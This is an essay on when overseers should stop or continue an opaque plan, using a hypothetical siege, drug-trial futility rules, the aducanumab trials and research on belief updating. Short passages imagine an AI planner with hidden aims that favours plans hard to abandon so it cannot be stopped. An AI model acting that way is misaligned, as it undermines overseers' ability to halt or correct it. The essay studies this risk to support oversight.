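Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Here it depends on how much the belief could still change and on what the command could still save later. When path uncertainty is large, even a year of bad results hardly changes the belief, so waiting for more reports about ground has very little option value. If stopping at nine months would leave less than about −69, the command should withdraw after the first unfavourable report.

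### Steps that cannot be undone

In the classic work on this problem, published in 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered whether to develop wild land when its value as wilderness would become clearer later. A society that preserves a valley can still dam it next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. They showed that a decision-maker who compares only the average benefits as estimated today will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore the value of being able to act on later information.

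Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can wait should invest only when a project's value exceeds its cost by some margin. The reasoning also applies to closing down. If a mine is expensive to reopen, its owner may sensibly run it at a loss for a while in case the copper price recovers.

At the port, neither withdrawing nor advancing is easy to reverse. If the force withdraws, it cannot return before the garrison starves, and advancing uses up its means of retreat. The command therefore cannot decide by following a rule to avoid irreversible steps. It has to ask which choice would leave it better able to use the information it expects.

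That question is easier to answer for a single order than for the whole campaign. Suppose the plan requires the force to demolish a bridge behind it in the sixth month, after which stopping at nine months would result in −90 instead of −60. If the command has had no earlier report and still has 60% confidence in the plan, the nine-month review is worth 4.8 with the bridge standing and nothing without it. The command should postpone the demolition if the delay would reduce the campaign's value by less than 4.8. It may not know the size of that reduction, since the besiegers might use the bridge to attack the force from behind, but it can at least ask the planner.

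### A small chance of catastrophe

The command may also face a result much worse than losing the port. Suppose that 5% of bad plans end at −1,000, because the besiegers destroy the relief force and go on to take the capital. At the outset, the chance of this is only 2%. Including it lowers the average result of a bad plan from −100 to −145 and raises the six-month threshold from 0.35 to 0.47. The command should now stop after two lost months instead of three, even though the monthly reports contain no sign of a catastrophe.

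If 10% of bad plans end that way, the threshold is 0.55 and one lost month is enough. The campaign was then not worth starting, because its expected result on the first day was −16. But a command that discovers the danger only at six months, and is still 60% sure of its plan, should continue, because the expected result of continuing is −16 and withdrawing would give −30.

Good early results may not remove the danger. After six good months, the command still had to assign a 19% chance to its planner being capable but having other aims. If letting such a planner finish would give the command an average outcome of −540 or worse, withdrawing is still the better choice.

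This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify stopping any plan. The command has to count the possible disasters of both continuing and stopping. If withdrawal also carries a 2% chance of losing the capital, stopping is worth about −49 instead of −30, and in the 5% case the threshold falls back from 0.47 to 0.39. The sizes and probabilities of such disasters are mostly guesses, so a threshold that depends on them is not reliable to two decimal places.

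### Plans that are worst in the middle

The salvage values at the port are all negative, so stopping halfway is worse than never having started. Many plans are like this because their early steps are useful only once the later ones follow. A surgeon who has opened a patient's chest has done harm that only the rest of the operation can justify. If Grant had halted halfway to Vicksburg, his army would have been in enemy territory without a supply line, and he would not have taken the city.

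Yielding plans are an extreme case. By the end of the third month, the force has given up the coast road and has not yet cut off the besiegers. Stopping then makes the loss of the road permanent and gives up the gain that yielding it was meant to make possible.

A setback can also lower the salvage value. Suppose bad news is four times as likely under a bad plan as under a good one, and so reduces the command's belief that the plan is good to 27% and the expected result of continuing to −45. If withdrawing would still leave −30, the command should withdraw. But if the news is that the enemy has cut the road home, withdrawing may leave only −60, and the command should continue even though it now thinks the plan is probably bad.

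An overseer of an opaque plan can often estimate its salvage value better than its quality. Staff officers who can't tell why the force is crossing a river can still work out how many trucks it would take to bring it back. Before execution begins, they can estimate the salvage value for each month of the plan and schedule reviews just before the steps that would sharply reduce it. They shouldn't rely on the planner's estimate, because a planner that wants to avoid being stopped benefits from a plan that is hard to abandon.

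### Between stopping and continuing

The command could withdraw half the force and continue with the other half. If half the force gains half as much and loses half as much, the result is the average of full withdrawal and full continuation, so it can never beat the better of the two. Continuing with a smaller force helps when it reduces the possible loss by more than the possible gain, or when the command can learn something before it decides about the rest.

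A reserve can do the first of these. Suppose holding back one brigade lowers a good plan's result from 100 to 90 but raises a bad plan's from −100 to −60, because the brigade can cover a retreat. The expected result is then 150p − 60, which is better than full commitment when p is below 0.8 and better than withdrawing at six months when p is above 0.2. When p is 0.6, the reserve raises the campaign's expected result from 20 to 30.

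With an opaque plan, however, the plan may depend on the brigade that looks spare. If holding that brigade back would turn a good plan into a bad one more than about 11% of the time, the command is better off leaving the plan alone. The command could reduce that risk by asking for a reserve before the planner writes the plan, so the planner can allow for it.

The command can also seek a more informative observation, for example by raiding the besiegers' depots to see how well stocked they are. At six months the 80/20 report is worth 6.8, so the command should be willing to give up as much as 6.8 to get it.

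*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) studies when such information justifies delay. A decision-maker stands between two rewards, one whose value it knows and one whose value it can estimate only from noisy observations. Time and movement both carry penalties, and it must reach a reward to collect it. Delay is most useful when the two rewards look about equally good and the penalty for waiting is small. In one example, a second observation leaves the decision-maker's estimate of the uncertain reward unchanged but changes its best move, because it is now more sure of the estimate.

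In another version, observations become more accurate as the decision-maker approaches the uncertain reward, so it may be best to move towards that reward even while the known one looks better. Similarly, commanders who lean towards withdrawal might send a column to the river crossing to find out how strongly the besiegers hold it, even though this makes the retreat longer.

Wang and colleagues also limit how long waiting for information can pay. If σ is the typical error of an observation, the next one after j observations can improve the expected reward by at most

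σ / √(2π × j × (j + 1))

This is 0.28σ after the first observation and 0.04σ after the tenth. In the worked example, no observation after the eighth could justify further delay. But the formula assumes that all observations are equally accurate and have independent errors. In a campaign whose evidence comes late, the ninth monthly report may be more informative than the third, so a command that stopped looking because it had learned little from the early reports would be making a mistake.

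### How many setbacks to tolerate

Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, work out when to give up on a project that keeps suffering setbacks. A worker's effort pushes the project towards a target, while chance moves it forwards or back. The owner receives a benefit if the project reaches the target, or a smaller salvage value if she stops it earlier. She can see the project's progress but not the worker's effort.

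Her best policy is to set a fixed floor on progress and stop if the project falls to it, regardless of how long the project has taken or how many setbacks it has had. In a special case with an exact solution, the distance from the target that she should tolerate grows with the square root of what she gains by finishing instead of stopping. If that gain quadruples, she should tolerate twice the distance.

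If the owner can see the worker's effort, more volatile progress makes her more patient, because good luck could finish the project and she can limit her losses from bad luck by stopping and taking the salvage value. When effort is hidden, she has to tie the worker's pay to progress and compensate him for the risk. This makes progress more expensive for her, so she stops sooner and chooses less ambitious targets. Greater volatility may then make her more or less patient.

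In the model, the owner can also pay a fixed cost to restart with a new approach, so she should drop a failing approach sooner than she would drop the whole project. At the port, if stopping at six months left time for a second plan, raising the value of stopping from −30 to −10, the threshold would rise from 0.35 to 0.45. Evidence with a ratio of 1.8 would then be enough to justify stopping. But if the same planner would write the second plan, the command should expect less of that plan because the first one failed.

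Bonatti and colleagues find that the owner should allow risky shortcuts while the target is far off and forbid them once it is near. When the target is far off, she loses little from a breakdown, because she still gets the salvage value she was close to accepting anyway. This result doesn't apply to the night assault at the port, since a failed assault destroys the force that the command would have saved by withdrawing.

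More importantly, a setback in their model means more work remains, but not that the project is worse than the owner thought. They leave uncertainty about project quality to future research. When a relief force loses ground, it has further to go and its plan is also less likely to be good, unless the plan may call for giving ground. The model also keeps salvage value constant, while the command's salvage value shrinks over time. A command should therefore be wary of copying the owner's patience with delay.

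### Stopping a drug trial for futility

Drug trials have formal rules for abandoning a treatment that seems to be failing. Partway through, statisticians calculate the conditional power, which is the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. A standard formula is

conditional power = Φ[ (z√t + θ(1 − t) − c) / √(1 − t) ]

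Here t is the fraction of the trial's information that has arrived, z is the test statistic so far, and c is the value z must reach at the end, usually about 2. θ is the average final value of z in a whole trial if every patient responded as the statisticians assume the later ones will. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The estimated chance of success depends heavily on θ. In an example from *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022), z is 0.32 at the halfway point. The trial has a 1.5% chance of success if later patients respond like the earlier ones, but a 65% chance if they respond as well as the trial's designers hoped. A drug that takes a year to work could easily produce weak early results followed by strong later ones, much as a yielding plan does. Statisticians can't determine from the early data alone which assumption is right.

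A good futility rule can still leave a trial almost as likely to detect a worthwhile effect. Emerson, a biostatistician, often recommends a design with four analyses, which stops for clear success as well as for futility. In a trial that would otherwise have a 97.5% chance of detecting such an effect, these analyses reduce the chance only to 96.6%. If the drug does nothing, the trial needs on average 58% of its planned patients. He judges a rule by this trade-off between detection and trial size, because conditional power is hard to interpret on its own and the same cut-off doesn't suit every stage.

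### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Each had about 1,640 patients, who received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for 18 months. Clinicians scored each patient's decline on an 18-point scale.

The futility rule would stop both trials if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The estimate of how later patients would respond combined the effects seen so far in the two trials. By the cut-off in December 2018, about half of the patients had been in the trials long enough to finish. Patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. The combined effect was close to zero, so the results met the rule, and Biogen stopped both trials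 in March 2019.

Six months later, Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. The final analysis used 65% more observations, collected before the announcement that the trials would stop.

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline at the interim analysis | 18% less | 15% more |
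| Decline in the final analysis | 22% less (p = 0.012) | 2% more (p = 0.83) |
| Interim conditional power, using each trial's own trend | 59% | 0% |

If Biogen had projected each trial from its own results, the rule would not have stopped either trial. Combining the results made sense only if the drug was doing equally well in both trials, and the interim data already gave reason to doubt that.

The rule also assumed that later patients would respond like earlier ones, although Biogen had changed the treatment partway through. In March 2017 it raised the high dose for the roughly two thirds of patients who carried a gene variant that makes a side effect of the drug more likely. Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure?* reports that 18% of the patients who enrolled before the change received the full course of high doses, compared with 49% of those who enrolled after. The interim analysis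 relied mostly on the earlier patients.

Emerson argues that Biogen should have dropped the futility analysis after changing the dose. To stop, his rule would have required a conditional power below 1.5% in both trials, and he would also have used data from patients who were only partway through. He estimates that another 15% to 20% of statistical information came in between the data cut-off and the decision to stop, and Biogen could have looked at it before deciding.

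The final results don't establish that the drug works, so they don't show that Biogen nearly abandoned a good one. If the drug has no effect, raising the dose made no difference and EMERGE succeeded by chance. Suppose an effective drug would succeed in each trial 90% of the time and a useless one 2.5% of the time. Exactly one success in two trials then has a probability of 18% if the drug works and 4.9% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of only 3.7. Two successes would have had a ratio of about 1,300. This calculation ignores the size of the effects, but it shows how much ENGAGE's failure weakens the case for the drug.

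Within the FDA, the US drug regulator, clinical reviewers favoured the drug and statisticians opposed it. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted ten to none, with one abstention, against accepting the evidence. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports their warning that the good results in EMERGE might not be real. The FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug reduced amyloid. It was using amyloid as a leading indicator of patients' decline, and Emerson objects that nobody had validated it as one.

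Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, defend much of the positive case. They argue that the FDA's statisticians misread the agreed testing procedure and wrongly dismissed EMERGE's secondary measures, all of which favoured the high dose. Combining four measures across both trials, and assuming a correlation of 0.3 between the measures, they estimate that the drug slowed decline by 20% (p = 0.0003). With a correlation of 0.5, which they describe as typical of earlier studies, the p-value would be about 0.002.

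Dickson and colleagues also think that the clinical reviewers set ENGAGE aside too quickly, and that the difference between the trials remains largely unexplained. The early stop made the difference harder to explain, because the trials ended with only about three quarters of the information Biogen had planned to collect.

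## How human overseers react to early results

Biogen stopped its Alzheimer's trials under a rule it had written in advance. Most overseers have no formula for how much a bad month should count, so they rely on judgement. Researchers who compare such judgements with Bayes' rule find that people overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence, depending partly on its strength.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

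In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) gave 500 people a problem with two decks of cards. The green deck held more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck held more diamonds than spades. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participant then stated the probability that it had picked each deck. The strength of the card as evidence varied across 16 levels. At the weakest, the decks were almost identical, so the card gave almost no information about which deck the computer had picked. At the strongest, about 95% of each deck was its majority suit.

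Nearly all participants changed their belief in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. On average, they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as informative. Overreaction gave way to underreaction when 64% of each deck was its main suit (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8). In a follow-up that also varied the prior odds, the switch came at 68%. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but none that showed people a single card or ball had used a mix closer to even than 60/40.

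If the strength of a piece of evidence is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign, the average response in the first experiment was roughly

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

People seem to make this error because they can tell which way evidence points more easily than how much it should change their beliefs. Someone who knows only that a card favours the green deck will make a moderate adjustment every time, which is too large for a weak card and too small for a strong one. The error was larger among participants whose answers were more erratic, and it shrank with practice.

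A single weak report does little harm, but misreading a series of them can make a command stop too early. Suppose each bad month at the port is only 1.1 times as likely under a bad plan as under a good one. A command that starts 60% sure of its plan, and would stop at 35%, should stop after eleven bad months. If it misreads each month according to the formula, it stops after seven. This calculation assumes the errors add up in full, which may be too pessimistic, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength.

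Their theory predicts instead that people who don't know which way the evidence points will react too little. A command that seriously considers the possibility of a yielding plan might therefore underreact to lost ground. But many commands would probably see lost ground as plainly bad, and they could react in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount.

Card decks differ greatly from a campaign, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate each team's chance of winning a hypothetical game after each successful or missed shot. They compared the answers with estimates from a calculator based on past games. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, but the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it. The switch from overweighting to underweighting came around the third quarter.

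Betting and options markets show the same pattern, although nobody knows the correct probabilities there. Researchers compared price movements with how much a Bayesian's beliefs should move. If a Bayesian gives an event probability p, the uncertainty about it is p(1 − p), and the squared changes in p must on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the last two weeks of an options contract, they moved by the right amount or too little. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are an imperfect record of beliefs.

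A command could apply the same test to its own record. If it starts a campaign with 60% confidence, its uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the squares of its changes in confidence should add up to 0.24 on average by the time it knows the outcome. If its confidence goes up or down by ten points every week for a year, the squares add up to 0.52. That could happen by chance in one campaign, but if it usually happens, the command is overreacting.

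The same misjudgement affects which evidence people seek. In Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), a working-paper version of the study, participants who could buy up to three signals of varying strength bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A command with the same habit would ask for more frequent reports of ground held when it could have ordered one raid on the enemy's depots.

### Noticing that a plan has gone wrong

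A plan can also begin well and fail later, so the overseer has to notice the change. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had 50 students watch a computer draw balls from a mostly red urn, which it might replace with a mostly blue one before any draw. The students knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, and they earned nine cents each time they predicted the next colour correctly. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not.

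When switches were rare and the urns looked much alike, the students started predicting blue when the chance that a switch had happened was on average only 11%. When switches were common and the urns very different, they waited until it was 90%. Massey and Wu conclude that people attend to the balls and neglect the conditions that produced them. Three blue balls in a row look much the same in either setting but are much weaker evidence of a switch in the first.

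A campaign reviewed monthly probably resembles the first setting, since monthly results are noisy and a sound plan seldom becomes unsound overnight. False alarms would then be the more likely mistake. However, the result depends on the task. When 40 other students stated probabilities instead of predicting colours, they reacted too little in 11 of the 12 settings, and still underreacted most when switches were common and the urns were very different.

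Overseers' reactions may also depend on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) found in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* that people given the same information underreacted when they judged the underlying state and overreacted when they forecast future outcomes. A command might therefore be fairly calm about whether its plan is good but too alarmed about where the force will be next month.

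Experience only partly solves the problem. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found that average performance improved with practice, but hardly improved in some of the twelve settings. How much people learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was.

### Judging competence from one answer

People do much better at some judgements of competence. In *Who knows what?*, Mercier, Morin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 848 people learned that a stranger had answered one trivia question correctly, such as how old the Sun is, and predicted which of 14 other questions on the same theme the stranger would get right. Their average predictions closely matched how often people who got the first question right also got each of the others right, accounting for 75% of the variation between pairs of questions.

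In a second study, the stranger sometimes got the first question wrong, and the predictions were at least as accurate. A Bayesian model that combined the question's difficulty with a prior belief about how much people know matched the average predictions better than two simpler rules did. One rule assumed that anyone who answers a question correctly knows at least that much and is equally likely to know any amount more.

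This seems to conflict with the card experiments, but the tasks differ in what people know beforehand. Participants' average estimates of question difficulty correlated at 0.95 with the true difficulty, so they could see that missing an easy question is damning, unlike missing an obscure one. They also had a lifetime's experience of what other people know. In the card experiments, participants had to work out the strength of the evidence from unfamiliar numbers, such as 202 cards out of 337.

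The command at the port is worse off than either group because it doesn't know how hard the siege is and has no comparable experience of what good planners do in their first month. The trivia players' accuracy shows that people can reason well about competence when they know how hard the task is, so an independent estimate of difficulty may help a command more than training in probability.

The close match also comes from averaging over many people, which cancels individual errors, whereas a campaign may have a single commander. Participants were less impressive at choosing what to ask next. They only modestly preferred informative questions, and a simple rule (ask something harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one) predicted their choices slightly better than the Bayesian model did.

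### Algorithms that people have seen err

An overseer may also hold an early mistake against a machine more than against a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In several of the experiments, the forecasts were of how well business-school applicants would do as students. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how far off they were.

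The model was more accurate than the human forecasters, yet people who had watched it make forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. It can be reasonable to think less of a model after seeing its errors, but these people were mistaken to switch to an alternative that made larger ones.

Later experiments support a narrower version of this. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, so there is no general distaste for machines. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but relied less on the algorithm once they had seen the advisers err. This gap disappeared when the adviser visibly improved with experience. In *Reducing algorithm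 aversion through experience* (Filiz and colleagues, 2021), people forecast share prices over 40 rounds with the help of a computer that was right 70% of the time, and feedback after each round made them more willing to use it.

These participants learned the right answer soon after each forecast and could see that the model was usually close. An overseer of a single siege sees ground lost in the first month and may have to wait a year for any result that could restore their trust. The loss may not even be an error. Before replacing an AI planner with human staff, the overseer should ask how often the staff's own plans lose ground in their first month.

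### What follows a dismissal

Investors who dismiss a manager can sometimes find out what they would have earned by keeping the manager, who goes on investing for other clients. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined about 3,400 American pension plans and similar institutions between 1994 and 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but after being hired, those managers on average did no better than their benchmarks. In cases where a fired manager could be compared with the replacement, the institution would have earned about as much by keeping the fired manager.

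*In-Season Head-Coach Dismissals and the Performance of Professional Football Teams* (van Ours and van Tuijl, 2016) makes a similar comparison using 14 seasons of the top Dutch football division. Teams did better after they dismissed a coach mid-season, but teams that kept their coach after falling short of expectations by a similar amount, as measured by bookmakers' odds, recovered about as well.

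Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A very bad result is usually due partly to bad luck, which is unlikely to be as bad the next time. Suppose relief forces gain an average of ten kilometres a month, and half the variance between them comes from lasting differences between planners and half from luck. If one force gains only two kilometres, it is eight below average. On average, four of those eight are due to the planner and four to luck, so the command should expect the same planner to gain about six kilometres next month.

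If the command brings in a planner of average ability, it should expect a monthly gain of ten kilometres. It may credit the new planner with the whole rise from two kilometres to ten, but half of that rise would have happened under the old planner. If the change of planner disrupts the campaign enough to lose four kilometres, the monthly gain still rises from two kilometres to six, but it would have reached six without the dismissal.

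The same thing happens after a good month. A force that gains 18 kilometres should expect to gain 14 the next month under the same planner, and an overseer who praised the planner in between might wrongly blame the praise for the drop. This is probably why the institutions that hired managers after a run of high returns were disappointed.

Neither study shows that dismissals are useless. The threat of dismissal may improve the work of people who keep their jobs, and a comparison between dismissed and retained managers wouldn't show that. Institutions also fire managers for reasons other than returns, such as the departure of key staff. Clubs may know things about a coach that bookmakers don't, in which case the teams that kept their coaches weren't comparable. Planners may also differ more in ability than investment managers do, so replacing a bad one may help more.

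### Plans that nobody sees finished

Goyal and Wahal could check whether the dismissals were justified because the fired managers kept investing. A command that withdraws from a siege never finds out how its plan would have ended. If withdrawing was a mistake, its records won't show it, so it may repeat the mistake.

Overseers who are too pessimistic about plans that start badly may never find out, because they stop those plans before seeing how they turn out. Suppose a command believes that only 30% of plans with bad starts are good, when the true figure is 60%, and that it stops any plan it gives less than a 35% chance of being good. It will stop every plan that starts badly, and after fifty campaigns it will still believe 30%. If it had instead believed 60% when the truth was 30%, it would have let those plans continue, seen most of them fail and corrected its estimate.

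Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect occurs whenever people gather less evidence after a bad start than after a good one, even if they don't stop completely.

In his example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice. If the average is positive, she tries it ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more. She then averages all her results. An early average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 because the ten later results dilute it. An early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Across many such learners, the mean of their final averages is −0.14 instead of zero, and 59% of them end up with a negative average.

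A learner who uses Bayes' rule avoids part of this problem because she gives three results less weight than twelve. Denrell shows that such learners' beliefs are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most learners still end up with beliefs below that average. Those who start with a bad impression gather little further evidence and mostly stay pessimistic, while some of those who start with a good impression later learn that it was wrong. A minority with very favourable beliefs keeps the average accurate. So if most commanders in an army distrust AI planners, that doesn't show that the planners are bad or that the commanders reasoned badly.

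People can also learn the wrong lesson when payoffs come late. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, describe factory managers who met their targets by making people work harder and cutting maintenance time. Output rose at once, and the breakdowns came later, so the managers concluded that pressure worked and that their workers were lazy. In the paper's computer model, a decision-maker divides resources between activities that pay off after different delays. All four learning methods tested could find the best division when there were no delays, but with delays they could settle on a worse one and treat it as the best available. This was true even of a fairly sophisticated statistical method that was given the general form of the relation between activities and payoffs.

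Overseers can correct for the hot stove effect by letting some plans, ideally chosen at random, continue after a bad start and recording how they end. This takes few resources with coding agents, and researchers were able to measure what early stopping would have lost because they had let the runs finish. A military command can hardly let a siege fail just to record the result, but it could use exercises, simulations, or small operations where failure would be tolerable.

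### Staying too long

Besides stopping plans too soon, people also persist with failing ones, especially those they chose themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get research money, while others inherited that choice from someone else. After learning how the funded division had done, they divided a further $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million, and students who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

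Nobody can say what the right amount was, because a struggling division might well need more money. But both groups had the same facts about the division, so the difference between them must come from having made the first decision. Psychologists call this effect escalation of commitment.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after controlling for performance. This might be reasonable, since draft position reflects scouts' knowledge of a player's talent, and one poor season isn't enough reason to discard that knowledge. When Camerer and Weber (1999) controlled more carefully for this possibility in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

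*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) found that California banks were more likely to write off bad loans after their senior managers had changed. The old managers may have been reluctant to admit their mistakes. New managers also have a motive to write off too much, because they can blame their predecessors for the losses and take credit for the recovery.

A command should continue with a plan that will probably fail if stopping would be worse, so persistence isn't always escalation. The test is whether someone who had no part in approving the plan would make the same choice given the same evidence. A command could have such a person conduct its reviews, though a newcomer may be too eager to dismiss the planner and take credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

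Even an overseer with no stake in the plan may stop too late, because people underreact to strong evidence. At nine months, the command should withdraw if the evidence against the plan has a likelihood ratio of at least 6. If it underreacts to a single strong report as much as the card players did, it won't withdraw until the ratio reaches about 13. The same overseer can overreact to weak reports in the first months and still respond too slowly to a decisive one.

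### Fabius before Cannae

Overseers can lose patience with a sound plan, as Rome did in its war against Hannibal. In 217 BC, after Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene, the Romans made Quintus Fabius Maximus dictator. He avoided pitched battles, followed Hannibal along the hills, attacked his foragers and waited for him to run short of men and food. Meanwhile, Hannibal burned some of the richest farmland in Italy. The Romans called Fabius the Delayer and gave his impatient deputy, Minucius, equal authority. Minucius attacked, fell into a trap and had to be rescued by Fabius.

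Fabius's six-month term then ended, and in 216 BC Rome sent an unusually large army to seek a decisive battle. Hannibal surrounded it at Cannae. Livy put the Roman dead at about 48,000, and Polybius at about 70,000. Rome went back to avoiding battle with Hannibal in Italy and eventually won the war.

Fabius had a yielding plan, and its early results looked like failure to anyone who judged it by the number of farms burned. As with Vicksburg, though, an overseer can't learn from one famous case how often patience works. The case doesn't even show that the Romans were wrong to give battle in 216, given what they knew, since a different deployment might have won at Cannae. Delay also didn't win the war by itself. Scipio ended it by invading Africa, which Fabius had opposed.
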